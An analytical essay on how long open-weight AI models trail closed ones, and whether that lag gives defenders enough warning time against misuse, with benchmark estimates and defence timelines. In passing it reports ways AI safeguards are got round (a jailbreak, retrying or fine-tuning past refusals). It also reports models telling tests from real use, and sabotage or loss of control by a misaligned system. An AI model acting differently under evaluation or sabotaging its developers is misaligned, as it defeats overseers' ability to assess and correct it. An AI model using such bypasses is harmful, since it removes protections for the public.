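# AI safety strategy if open-weight models leave no warning time

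## What the lag is and why it is treated as warning time

A large AI model of the kind behind ChatGPT or Claude is essentially a very long list of numbers, called weights or parameters. Training sets these numbers, which determine how the model turns a request into an answer. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. A closed model stays on machines its developer controls, and customers can use it only through the developer's service. People often call open-weight models "open source", usually inaccurately, because most developers who publish weights keep their training data and code private.

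The most capable models have mostly been closed. The frontier is the highest level of capability that any model has reached at a given date, and the closed frontier is the highest level that any closed model has reached. Open-weight models have tended to reach each level some months after a closed model did, and this delay is called the lag. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) is a government body that tests advanced models. In July 2026, its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated a lag of four to seven months for hacking skills.

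The institute describes the lag as "preparation time" for defenders, and many safety plans treat it the same way. A closed model reveals a new ability while its developer can still control who uses it, so governments and companies can prepare before open-weight models make that ability available to everyone. If the lag shrinks to weeks or disappears, these plans lose the months of preparation they depend on.

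### Why nobody can take an open release back

A developer can release a closed model's weights at any later date, but nobody can recall them after release. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev et al., 2026) treats this asymmetry as a defining feature of the problem. The framework is joint work by Concordia AI, a Chinese safety organisation, and Z.ai, a company that releases open-weight models, so it does not come from opponents of openness.

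A developer cannot obey an order to restrict a model once strangers have copied its weights. Anthropic could obey such an order in June 2026 because the two models involved, Fable and Mythos, were closed. Amazon had told White House officials about a jailbreak, a way of getting past a model's refusals, in Fable. On 12 June the White House put export controls on both models, and Anthropic pulled them entirely, according to the Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power*. Officials lifted the restrictions at the end of the month, as the legal publication Lawfare reported.

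Short of withdrawing a closed model, its developer can watch for suspicious use, ban accounts, or repair a weakness for every user at once. A developer who releases the weights loses these powers and most safeguards, the measures that stop a model from helping with harm. Filters and monitoring run on the developer's servers alongside the model, so a person who runs the weights elsewhere can leave them out. Trained refusals are part of the downloaded model, but users can undo them by fine-tuning, a short round of further training on examples they choose. Only one person needs to succeed, because, as Tse and colleagues note, the altered copy can then circulate. Sometimes fine-tuning is unnecessary. DeepSeek V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, occasionally refused a hacking task when UK AISI tested it, but the testers got past the refusals by trying again a few times.

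Some obstacles to misusing open-weight models remain. Hosting sites can take a model down, but the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) observes that this hinders many casual users and not a determined one who can find another copy. The largest models also need costly hardware and skilled staff, so Tse and colleagues expect the added risk at the frontier to come mainly from well-resourced groups. Licence terms are a weaker obstacle. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites the alleged use of Meta's open-weight models for Chinese military purposes, which Meta's licence prohibited. People still disagree about whether the benefits of openness, including private use and independent research, are worth this loss of control.

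### Thresholds, triggers and the order of events they assume

A capability threshold is a stated level of dangerous ability that calls for stronger measures. For example, OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology and chemistry covers a model that gives novices meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat, beyond what the tools of 2021 offered. OpenAI counts anyone with a basic relevant technical background as a novice. The evaluation group METR compared twelve company policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) and found capability thresholds in nine. California law now requires large frontier developers to publish how they define and assess their thresholds.

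An evaluation trigger is a rule that puts a measure into effect when a test shows that a model has reached a threshold. The general form, "if a model can do X, protections Y must be in place," is called an if-then commitment. The Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) gives a detailed example. The imagined user is a malicious person with a college education but no deep expertise, who has perhaps $50,000 and six months. The model reaches the threshold if its advice would give that person a substantial chance, say more than one in ten, of making and releasing a catastrophic weapon.

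Nobody can run that experiment, so testers use substitutes, which range from laboratory exercises with harmless organisms to written questions about biology. The simplest substitutes are easier than the real task, so a model that does badly on them is probably not dangerous in this respect, but one that does well may or may not be. Some developers therefore set the trigger to fire when a model comes near the threshold, before there is proof that it has crossed. The result also depends on elicitation, the effort testers make to bring out everything a model can do, because a better prompt or extra tools can reveal an ability that a quick test missed. A threshold crossing is undetected if nobody notices it at the time, through testing or otherwise. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish a test from real use, which makes undetected crossings harder to rule out.

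The scheme assumes a particular order of events. First, a developer trains a closed model that is ahead of all others. Tests show that it has crossed a threshold, or cannot rule it out, as happened to several developers in 2025. The developer then adds safeguards and tightens security around the weights, while people outside the company (officials, vaccine makers, software maintainers) learn what is coming and start preparing. An open-weight model reaches the same level some months later, by which time those outside preparations should be finished.

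That last stage matters more than company policies suggest. A developer's filters protect the public only against misuse of that developer's model. Once an open-weight model can do the same thing, someone the filters block can use it instead, if they have the means to run it. The developer's measures are therefore mostly useful during the lag, and lasting protection has to come from outside the developer.

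The trigger also depends on a company's willingness to act on it. Until February 2026, Anthropic's policy, the first of its kind, committed the company to pause if it could not put the required protections in place. Williams and Freund report in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the company dropped this pledge, arguing that pausing alone would give the lead to less careful rivals. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now lists the measures the company plans to take itself for each threshold, along with stricter ones that it recommends to the whole industry but will not promise to take alone. Williams and Freund also mention that the burdensome requirements triggered by a threshold had given the company an incentive not to declare it crossed, which was a second reason for the change. Any plan that begins when the trigger is met therefore relies partly on a company to report that its own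 model has crossed a threshold.

Developers of open-weight models have even less margin for error, because they can't add safeguards after release. Tse and colleagues conclude that these developers need to set their triggers more conservatively.

### The adaptation buffer

The best-known name for the lag as time to build defences comes from Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (April 2025), she responded to a paper by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who wanted to keep dangerous models away from terrorists indefinitely by tracking advanced chips, locking down weights and building in safeguards. Toner agrees that AI may make massively harmful attacks much easier, that someone will attempt them, and that society is not set up to prevent them. She disagrees with the proposed remedy, and her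 argument starts from costs.

Although the world's best model keeps getting more expensive to train, the cost of matching a level already reached falls quickly. According to Toner, a task that needs a world-class computing cluster can often run on a high-end gaming chip only a couple of years later.

A policy can therefore have one of two kinds of target. A frontier target concerns whichever systems are the most advanced at the time. A government has this kind of target if it wants to know how fast AI is progressing or to limit how many actors can build the largest clusters. Frontier systems are few, expensive and conspicuous. A fixed-capability target concerns one level of ability, such as enough skill to help a novice hack the US power grid or engineer smallpox in a garage. The cost of reaching that level drops over time, so a regulator must watch a growing number of people and machines.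 Toner compares this to a world in which a nuclear weapon needed less and less uranium, until inspectors had to watch anyone with a large enough plot of land. Terrorist misuse is a fixed-capability problem, so trying to deny terrorists the capability permanently would become more invasive and less effective the longer it went on.

Toner instead proposes treating the gap between frontier models and widely available ones as an adaptation buffer, a limited period in which people know what attackers will soon be able to do and can build defences against it. Her examples include helping operators of critical infrastructure rework their security, building the newest models' skills into defensive software before attackers have them, screening orders for synthetic DNA, and stockpiling protective equipment. She offers these as a sketch and says she is not an expert in cybersecurity or biosecurity.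 They all add to societal resilience, which is a society's ability to prevent, withstand and recover from harm done with AI, whichever model someone used.

Toner favours two ways to lengthen the buffer. One is to delay wide availability by limited means, including the existing practice of keeping frontier models private while open equivalents follow months or years later. The other is to forecast specific abilities sooner, because she says the buffer starts once there is a clear forecast, which can come before any model fully has the ability. By that definition, the buffer for models that help novices make known pathogens had already started by April 2025, since OpenAI had described its own models as "on the cusp" of giving such help.

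Toner does not promise that the lag will be long enough. Several new threats might arrive within a few years of one another. A new technique might suddenly make models already in circulation much better at hacking, or it might be very hard to get infrastructure operators to act. If AI advances that fast, Toner writes, "I don't particularly like our chances."

A shrinking lag weakens the constructive half of this argument, which needs time to work. With no lag, the only time left is whatever forecasting can provide before the first model arrives. The case against permanent denial rests on falling costs, so it is unaffected if open-weight models catch up sooner.

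Even a long lag may give less warning than the calendar suggests. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, a mathematical model of release decisions, starts from the point that withholding delays only those who have no other route to the same ability. A state agency or a rich criminal group may steal weights, buy access through intermediaries, or use distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. Suppose the developer gives chosen defenders early access. Let T_P be the time until they have protection in place, T_S the time until a sophisticated adversary has an adequate substitute, and τ the time until the developer releases the model publicly. The defenders have a real head start only if

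T_P < min(T_S, τ).

An open-weight model from another company is one such substitute, but it may not be the first. The warning time against the best-equipped attackers is therefore at most as long as the lag.

All of this concerns misuse, meaning harm that people do with AI. Loss of control is a different threat, in which an AI system acts outside human direction and people cannot regain control of it. Toner makes her argument only for misuse and is much less hopeful that adaptation would help with loss of control. Anthropic expects the near-term danger of sabotage by a misaligned system to lie mostly in systems that AI companies use internally. That harm could begin before any outsider has a copy, so the months before an open-weight equivalent appears would not serve as warning time. Tse and colleagues leave loss of control out of their framework because they see no substantial evidence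 that open release makes it worse than closed release does.

### What a lag of zero removes

The table below compares two versions of 2027 using one threshold, helping novices make a known pathogen. The dates are invented, and so are the five months allowed for the defence, which is to overhaul how suppliers screen DNA orders.

| Date | Lag of six months | Lag of zero |
|---|---|---|
| 11 January | Tests show that a closed model has crossed the threshold. The trigger fires. | The same happens. On the same day another developer posts open weights of equal ability. |
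| 25 January | The closed developer finishes adding filters and tightening security. | It finishes the same work. People whom the filters turn away can download the other model. |
| 1 February | DNA suppliers begin their overhaul. | They begin the same overhaul. |
| 1 July | The new screening works. No open-weight model has the ability yet. | The new screening works, 171 days after the ability became public. |
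| 11 July | An open-weight model reaches the threshold. | |

The testing is equally good in both columns, but in the right-hand one the trigger fires when the capability is already public, so every response it starts comes late. A defence's lead time is the time from the decision to build it until it protects people. If people make that decision when the trigger fires, the public goes unprotected for the lead time minus the lag, or for the whole lead time if the lag is zero.

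Real cases will be less abrupt. A model that matches the frontier may need hardware that few people own, so it may be available to download before most people can afford to run it. A developer may also sell access to a model before publishing its weights. The Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint study by UK AISI and the American government's testing centre, examined the model before the planned publication date and found it well below the newest frontier models at hacking. If it had matched them, its hosted release would have given at most eleven days' warning. Özcan and colleagues warn that if nobody tests an open-weight model before its release, people may discover that it crossed a threshold only after someone has misused it.

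Planners have four broad responses. They can build defences before any trigger is met, so that the defences are ready when the capability arrives. They can limit open release by withholding or delaying the weights of models that reach a threshold. They can make catching up harder by limiting distillation and access to training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model. Or they can accept that models will cross some thresholds undetected, and prepare to notice the harm quickly and recover from it.

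## Measuring how much warning remains

How much a planner can rely on any of these responses depends on how long the lag is now. Estimates published in 2026 range from about two months to about ten, mostly because researchers measured different things.

### How to compute a lag

To compute a lag, an analyst takes an open-weight model's score on some test and the date its weights became public, looks up the first closed model that scored at least as high, and subtracts that model's release date. For a score s,

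lag(s) = t_open(s) − t_closed(s),

where t_open(s) is the first date on which any open-weight model reached s, and t_closed(s) is the first date on which any closed model did.

Raschka (2026) ran this calculation in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, using an index that puts models from different years on one scale. The weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scored 337, came out on 4 November 2026, 64 days after Anthropic's closed model Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level. Measured on 3 December, the lag was 93 days, because no better open-weight model had appeared in the 29 days since Kimi's release.

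The warning lasted 64 days, while only closed models had the ability. The 93-day figure is the time since the best ability now available for download first appeared. It grows daily and drops when a stronger open-weight model comes out. Treating it as preparation time would overstate the warning by about a month.

A lag can be measured only after an open-weight model has closed the gap, so nobody yet knows the lag for Claude Fable 5.2, which led the index on 3 December with a score of 368. Past lags show no steady trend. At release, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind in 2024, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind in 2025 and Kimi K3 was 95 days behind in 2026. Raschka also puts Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, at 175 days behind. That figure is useful for judging American developers but of little use for estimating warning time, because Kimi K3.1 Pro had passed Ergo's score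 four weeks before Ergo came out.

### What the main tests found

UK AISI based its July 2026 estimate on two kinds of hacking test. The first was a set of 70 narrow tasks, each testing a single skill, such as taking a program apart to see how it works. Eighteen suit someone with a technical background and little security experience, while eight require an expert with ten or more years of experience. Each model had five attempts per task. The second was a cyber range, a simulated network that the model must break into without human help. The main range, The Last Ones, requires a 32-step attack on a company network of about 20 machines, which the institute estimates would take a human expert roughly 20 hours.

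The institute gives the cyber range results less weight because it has only a few ranges. The simulated network also has no defenders, and when a model stalls partway, testers can't tell whether it lacked the hacking skill or lost track of a long plan. In internal tests of open-weight models released between January and September 2025, the institute had found lags of 6 to 10 months. Its new figure is 4 to 7 months, about a third shorter.

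The American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) covers a wider field. In April 2026 CAISI tested DeepSeek V4-Pro on nine benchmarks, or standard sets of tasks, in hacking, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. To combine them it borrowed from item response theory, a method for school examinations that estimates the students' ability and the questions' difficulty together. If model i has ability θ_i and task j has difficulty δ_j, the model succeeds with probability

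p_ij = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ_i − δ_j)).

In this equation, a model whose ability equals a task's difficulty succeeds half the time. Fitting the equation to all the results gives each model one ability score, and the lag follows from the date when the best American models had the same score. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) applied this method to the strongest open-weight model of that June, both overall and for hacking alone. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) estimated the same model's lag with a commercial index of general ability and the same kind of subtraction Raschka used.

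| Open-weight model | Test | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4-Pro (April 2026) | Benchmarks DeepSeek chose, as compared by CAISI | about 2 months |
| | Narrow hacking tasks, UK AISI | 5 months |
| | The Last Ones, UK AISI | more than 7 months |
| | Five domains combined, CAISI | about 8 months |
| GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | General index, yaroslavvb | 3.4 months |
| | Narrow hacking tasks, UK AISI | 4 months |
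| | Hacking benchmarks, CAISI | 4 months |
| | Overall ability, CAISI | 6 months |
| | The Last Ones, UK AISI | just under 7 months |

The lag for DeepSeek V4-Pro varies fourfold depending on the test. The UK institute's headline range of four to seven months applies to GLM-5.2, which is better at hacking than V4-Pro.

Kimi K3 was released in July. In a joint test by UK AISI and CAISI, it reached step 17 of The Last Ones on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the most capable American models. It completed the whole attack in one attempt out of ten, while the two best closed models did so in six and seven. The testers also used ExploitBench, in which a model tries to turn 41 known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine into working attacks. The most serious outcome is running code of the model's own choosing on the target. Kimi K3 never achieved this, while the strongest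 closed models did so for 20 of the 41 flaws on average.

The two governments did not state Kimi K3's lag in months, but it can be calculated for one milestone. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range* (2026), Anthropic's closed Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete The Last Ones, a result the institute reported in April. The lag before an open-weight model completed it once was therefore about three months, and in July that model was still far from completing it reliably.

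In August Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 with scores from its own testing. eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports that GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known flaws, just above the 83.8% of Anthropic's Mythos 5. On ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4%, well below Mythos 5's 78.0%. CAISI had measured Mythos Preview at 57.2% on ExploitBench, so if the two set-ups are comparable, GLM-5.3 roughly matched the closed frontier as of April.

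That fits the October estimate from the research group Epoch AI. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, placed GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind on an index of hacking tests. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe the model as level with the top closed models of "6-7 months ago", which suggests that Epoch counted back from October. Z.ai had planned to publish the weights at the end of August, so the lag at release would have been closer to five months.

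Epoch AI also has a general index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. In October 2025 it reported that open-weight models had lagged by an average of about three months since January 2023 (3.5 before rounding, with a 90% interval from 1.1 to 5.3). In May 2026 it reported a lag of four months. The increase may be partly due to a change of method. The first study measured how long open-weight models took to reach each score. The second measured how far behind the best available open-weight model was on each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, so its average includes time spent waiting for the next release, as Raschka's 93-day figure does.

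The May figure also uses a lenient definition of catching up. Epoch AI repeatedly resampled its benchmark data and counted an open-weight model as caught up if it beat the closed model in at least 5% of the samples. If Epoch AI had required the open-weight model to have the higher score outright, the estimated lag would have been six months instead of four.

### Why the estimates disagree

A general score can overstate or understate how far open-weight models lag in a dangerous skill. CAISI found GLM-5.2 closer to the frontier in hacking than overall. Epoch AI's figures point the other way, with a lag of four months on the general index in May and six to seven months on hacking in October, though a new open-weight leader had appeared in between. These differences arise partly because developers choose which skills to train. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026)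 reports that Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 on hacking tasks in controlled environments. Developers may neglect other skills, which could explain the lag of about seven months that Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists on a test of reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly.

Biology is harder to assess because the available finding is vague. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports a finding by the nonprofit SaferAI that GLM-5.2 was "only a few months behind" GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on hacking and biology tasks. A planner can't plan a vaccine or screening programme around that estimate, and applying the better-measured hacking lag to biology would be a guess.

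The measured lag depends at least as much on whether the test questions are public as on their subject. On the benchmarks DeepSeek selected for its own report, V4-Pro looked about as capable as models two months old. CAISI had committed to its set of benchmarks in advance, and some of them were unpublished. On PortBench, a private test that asks a model to rewrite software in another programming language, V4-Pro scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. On GPQA-Diamond, a public set of graduate-level science questions, V4-Pro scored 90% and GPT-5.5 scored 96%. A wider 2026 comparison across 17 benchmarks found lags of roughly 8 to 10 months on the private ones and 4 to 6 months on the public ones.

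The most likely reason open-weight models lag further behind on private tests is that their developers tune them harder towards public ones, an explanation Epoch AI considers plausible. If so, the longer lag on private tests is a better guide to what a model can do on an unfamiliar job, such as attacking a network that no benchmark covers. That lag may be somewhat overestimated, though, because testers who want to keep their questions secret often run open-weight models through outside hosting companies, and a badly configured copy scores lower than the original.

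Weak elicitation also makes open-weight models look further behind than they are. UK AISI made no special effort to get the best performance from the open-weight models it tested, and thinks its results slightly understate their capabilities. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 scored 5 to 10% lower in mathematics without a prompt that Z.ai had supplied. An attacker who downloads a model can spend as long as they like looking for such prompts, and can also keep improving the model itself.

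Unreleased models, by contrast, make the real lag longer than the measured one. Raschka and Epoch AI can only date a closed model from its release, and by then it may have existed for months. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan et al., 2026) puts the time between the end of training and release at 218 days for GPT-4 and 114 days for the model behind Claude Fable 5, assuming that the latter's training ended in mid-February 2026. An open-weight model that matched Fable 5 three months after Fable 5's release would then be almost seven months behind the first model with that ability.

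That hidden time is useful only to people who know about it. With Fable 5, some of it served as warning, because UK AISI reported on the closely related Mythos Preview in April, about two months before Fable 5 went on sale. If a company tells nobody what its unreleased model can do, the true lag is longer, but the extra time doesn't help outside defenders.

### How the lag could reach zero

None of these measurements puts the lag at zero, although open-weight models have nearly caught up with or passed closed ones on a few public benchmarks. GLM-5.3 led on CyberGym, and Cloutier and colleagues accept that Kimi K3 may outscore Fable 5 on their own set of tests, although they still prefer Fable for daily work. But Kimi K3 was 95 days behind on Raschka's index and far behind in the two governments' hacking tests, so a win on a public benchmark is weak evidence that no warning time remains. The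 trend also differs between studies. The hacking lag measured by UK AISI shortened between 2025 and 2026, while the comparison of 17 benchmarks found that the gap had grown since DeepSeek-R1 came out in January 2025.

The lag could still vanish quickly, most simply if a frontier developer published its weights, which would require no technical progress. Meta came close in July 2024 with Llama 3.1 405B, which Epoch AI rated level with the best closed model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, until OpenAI released o1-mini that September. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had been on sale for 33 days when Meta published, so there was still some warning. There would be none if a company released the weights of a record-setting model on the day it announced the model. Meta has since kept a strong model closed. Its Muse Spark of April 2026 scored about the same on Epoch AI's general index as Claude Opus 4.6, which was then two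 months old. If Meta had published Muse Spark's weights, the lag on that index would have immediately fallen to about two months.

Faster copying would shorten the lag more gradually. Cloutier and colleagues divide recent history into eras, each opened by a new kind of closed model, and find that the time open-weight developers take to catch an era's first model has halved with each era. They needed 8.5 months to match OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1-preview, and 4.8 months to pass Claude Opus 4.5, which opened the era of models that work as agents. Another halving would bring the lag to about ten weeks. However, three eras provide little evidence for a forecast, and the pattern depends on which model is chosen to mark the start of an era. Open-weight developers took six months to pass GPT-5.2, Opus 4.5's closest rival.

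There are still reasons to expect copying to speed up. Developers can use distillation, and some gains need no new large training run. *GLM-5.3*, Z.ai's page for that model, attributes every improvement over GLM-5.2 to post-training, the stage that refines an existing base model. Scores on tests of exploiting flaws more than doubled in the two months between the announcements, and Z.ai says hacking ability grew faster than it expected. Copying alone could cut the lag to weeks, but not to zero, because there must first be something to copy. Reaching zero would take an independent advance or one of the other routes.

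Theft could eliminate the warning time in a day, since the thief gets the developer's own model. In March 2023 someone posted the weights of Meta's first LLaMA model on a public forum, about a week after Meta had begun sharing them with approved researchers. A similar leak from a frontier developer would end the warning time against everyone with the hardware to run the model. A spy agency would more likely keep its copy secret, so the warning time against that agency would disappear without any change in benchmark results or published lags. If the theft happened in the months between training and release, the thief would have the model's abilities before the public knew they existed, and the lag against that thief would be negative.

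The last route is a slowdown among closed developers while others carry on. Axios reported in August that some American labs were slowing releases over security risks as Chinese labs pressed ahead. If a company keeps training and only delays its releases, only the measured lag shrinks, and defenders lose little provided the company tells them what is coming. But if it stops advancing, open-weight developers who keep up their pace will close a four-month lag in about four months. Something similar happened after GPT-4, when OpenAI worked on making the model cheaper and faster instead of more capable. Cloutier and colleagues found that DeepSeek V3 had nearly matched GPT-4o by December 2024, though by then OpenAI had opened a new lead with o1-preview. Without such a lead, the next dangerous ability could appear first in an open-weight model, and defenders would have no closed model to learn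 from.

### Reporting a lag for one capability

A single figure for "the lag" leaves out most of this. A more useful record has one entry for each dangerous capability, compiled as follows.

1. Name the ability and the standard for having it. "Good at hacking" is too loose, whereas "completes The Last Ones at least once in ten attempts" is something a tester can check.
2. Find the date when people outside the company first learned that a closed model met the standard, and the date when the weights of an open-weight model that met it became public. The warning is the time between them. Note the closed model's release date as well, because most published lags start there.
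3. Test both models on the same tasks with the same budget, using unpublished tasks where possible. Turn off the closed model's filters, as CAISI does, and put real effort into eliciting the open-weight model.
4. Give a short and a long figure. For the short one, count a statistical tie or a single success as catching up. For the long one, require an equal score or equal reliability.
5. If no open-weight model has met the standard, write "at least" and the number of days so far. Do not fill the space with an average from other skills.
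6. Date the entry, and repeat the test whenever a leading open-weight model comes out.

For The Last Ones, the entry at the end of July 2026 would be about three months if the standard were one success in ten attempts. There would be no final figure for a standard of six in ten, because Kimi K3 had not reached it. Someone deciding when a defence must be ready should use the three-month figure, because a success rate of one in ten is enough for an attacker who can keep trying.

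The institute's harder range, Zero Energy, has stronger security and no planted way in. On 1 December 2026, AISI reported that two closed models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, had solved it in every completed run. If outsiders first learned that day that models could solve it, the entry for Zero Energy on 5 December would be "at least four days".

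## Comparing the warning with the time that defences take

Three months of warning, the figure for The Last Ones, may be enough for a company to update its software, but it is far too short for replacing an air traffic control system. People also have to learn of a danger and agree on a response before they start building a defence, and those steps use up warning time too. The warning is long enough if

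r + d + b ≤ L + f.

- r is the time to recognise and disclose the capability. It runs from the day a closed model has the capability until the people who must act know about it.
- d is the time those people take to decide, which includes finding the money and giving the order.
- b is the lead time of the defence, counted from that decision.
- L is the lag.
- f is any notice gained before a closed model shows the capability, for instance from a forecast that people believe and act on.

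If defences against a capability take longer to put in place than the warning time allows, the difference is how long people stay unprotected after an open-weight model gains that capability.

L and r must be counted from the same day, so if a developer keeps a finished model secret for some months, those months add equally to both and cancel out. If the warning comes from a forecast, r is the time officials take to hear of the forecast and accept it. This could take a long time, because nobody can show them a working model. Toner lists uplift trials, in which AI companies measure how much a model helps people with dangerous biology, as part of the work that makes such forecasts clearer.

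The sum is also accurate only if each step starts after the previous one ends. Engineers can often begin cheap preparatory work while officials are deciding, so the real total may be somewhat shorter.

### One defence under three lags

As an illustration, suppose that nobody forecast the capability, and that recognition takes one month, the decision two months and the defence itself two months. The five-month lag falls within UK AISI's range for hacking.

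| Lag | Time needed (r + d + b) | Time available (L + f) | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five months | 5 months | 5 months | none |
| Six weeks | 5 months | 1.5 months | 3.5 months |
| Zero | 5 months | 0 | 5 months |

If the lag is five months, the defence is ready on the day the open-weight model appears, and any delay makes it late. If the lag is six weeks, the model appears while officials are still deciding how to respond. Even a defence that took no time to build would be six weeks late, so hiring more engineers could not close the gap. Agreeing on the response beforehand would help more, because it would cut d, the time spent deciding, to zero and reduce the shortfall to six weeks.

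At a lag of zero the inequality becomes

r + d + b ≤ f.

Only the forecast is left on the right-hand side, so every defence that takes any time must start before anyone has seen the capability in a model.

Defenders might also recognise new capabilities later than they do now. CAISI published its assessment of GLM-5.3's hacking skills on 17 September 2026, about three weeks after Z.ai released the weights. Defenders already knew roughly what to expect, because closed models had shown similar skills in the spring. If GLM-5.3 had been the first model of any kind with those skills, people would have been downloading it for about three weeks before the government published its findings.

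### The same sum with real dates

A US government order from 2026 gives a rough idea of realistic values. In April, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it describes as the first model able to build sophisticated, complete cyberattack tools without human help. On 10 June, CISA (2026), the US cybersecurity agency, ordered federal agencies to repair their most dangerous software flaws faster. It warned that AI might further shorten the time between the release of a fix and an attack on systems without it. Agencies must meet the new deadlines from 7 December.

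Recognition and decision together therefore took about two months, and the lead time was 180 days, making about eight months in total. *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), an analysis published by Anthropic, reports that open-weight models with comparable skills took about five months to appear. The shortfall of about three months is approximate, because CISA did not tie its order to one model and was also updating two older directives. Some agencies may also have met the deadlines early.

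Work done in advance shortened part of the response. FedRAMP (2026), the programme that certifies cloud services for federal use, had planned to make similar rules mandatory on 1 June 2027, with a grace period until January 2028. After CISA's order, it brought the start date forward to 7 December 2026 and the end of the grace period to March 2027. The rules could take effect almost six months sooner because FedRAMP had published a first version in August 2025 and tested them with cloud companies.

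### How long defences take

Installing a patch, a software update that repairs a flaw, is among the quickest defences, but large organisations are slow to do it. CyberScoop's *Attackers hit vulnerabilities hard last year, making exploits the top entry point* reports figures that the telecoms company Verizon gathered from more than 13,000 organisations. The median time to patch a flaw fully was 43 days, up from 32 a year earlier. The organisations had fully patched only 26% of the flaws on CISA's list of flaws that attackers are known to use.

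The credit-rating agency Moody's found a longer median delay, of 87 days for flaws that attackers are known to use and 107 days for others (Poireault, 2026, *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody’s Finds*). Moody's counted from the public disclosure of a flaw, while Verizon seems to have counted from its detection on an organisation's own systems, which may explain some of the difference. Both sets of data predate Mythos Preview, so practice may have changed since. Half the flaws are still open at the median, so it also understates the time needed to patch most of them.

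Patches reach users faster when software updates itself. *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026), another study from Anthropic, looked at 18 security fixes for the Firefox browser. The median fix reached users in a new release 19 days after Mozilla, Firefox's developer, made it public. When a company manages its Windows computers through Microsoft's automatic service, a patch typically reaches 90% of them in seven days, and a forced restart follows on day 11.

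Replacing old equipment takes far longer. Companies replace office computers every three to seven years, but industrial devices stay in service for 10 to 30, according to Smart Industry's *‘Legacy’ cyber risk*. In 2023 the US aviation regulator judged 51 of its 138 air traffic control systems unsustainable, partly because spare parts had run out, according to *Air Traffic Control* (2024) by GAO, which audits federal programmes for Congress. GAO found in December 2024 that nine of the replacement projects will need an average of 12 years and 8 months to finish deployment. Air traffic control is an extreme case, and GAO attributes part of the delay to the regulator's failure to divide projects into manageable pieces. But even if a well-run programme halved that average, it would still need more than six years.

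The best case on record for vaccines is Operation Warp Speed, which the US government began in May 2020 to speed up Covid-19 vaccines. Scientists had published the virus's genome that January. American regulators authorised the first vaccine on 11 December 2020, and every adult in the country was eligible by 19 April 2021. In a July 2026 statement on open-weight models, Anthropic cited the programme as evidence that defence against engineered pandemic viruses takes years even in the best case. The US timeline was shorter, at about 15 months from genome to eligibility for all adults, but it leaves out most of the world's population. Vaccine developers also built on years of earlier research on related coronaviruses, and comparable research might not exist for another pathogen.

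Laws can take years to take effect after a legislature passes them. CSIS's *Securing U.S. Critical Infrastructure against Evolving Cyber Threats* describes a 2022 American law that requires operators of critical infrastructure to report cyber incidents to CISA within 72 hours. The requirement depended on detailed rules, and the law gave CISA two years to propose them and another 18 months to finish them. CISA's June order was much quicker because the agency already had the legal power to issue it.

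| Defence | What the figure covers | Time | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software patch | Managed Windows computers, until forced restart | 11 days | Xiao and colleagues |
| | Firefox, from public fix to release | 19 days (median) | Xiao and colleagues |
| | Organisations, until a flaw is fully patched | 43 days (median) | CyberScoop |
| | Organisations, from disclosure of a flaw already in use by attackers | 87 days (median) | Poireault |
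| Order under existing law | CISA's patching order, from issue to binding deadlines | 180 days | FedRAMP |
| Vaccine | Covid-19, from genome to first US authorisation | 11 months | Public record |
| | Covid-19, from genome to eligibility of all US adults | 15 months | Public record |
| New law | US incident-reporting law, from passage to final rules | up to 3.5 years | The law's own timetable |
| Replacing old systems | Nine US air traffic control projects | 12 years 8 months (average) | GAO |

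Most of these figures measure b alone. The 3.5 years for the reporting law, for example, leave out the time Congress spent debating it. Some defences also have a hidden delay at the start. One organisation told GAO that more than a year often passes between the first report to CISA of a flaw in industrial equipment and its public disclosure, and many operators can't begin to respond until the flaw is public.

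### Epoch AI's test of unshipped security fixes

Publishing a fix can help attackers, because the changed code contains clues to the flaw. The patch gap is the time between a fix becoming public and users receiving it. Mozilla puts security fixes into Firefox's public source code before it releases the next version, and describes them as ordinary improvements. Until recently the risk was modest, because few experts could work out an attack from a fix, and doing so took them a long time. Xiao and colleagues cite a 2020 analysis in which 16 of 25 publicly disclosed flaws took a month or more to exploit.

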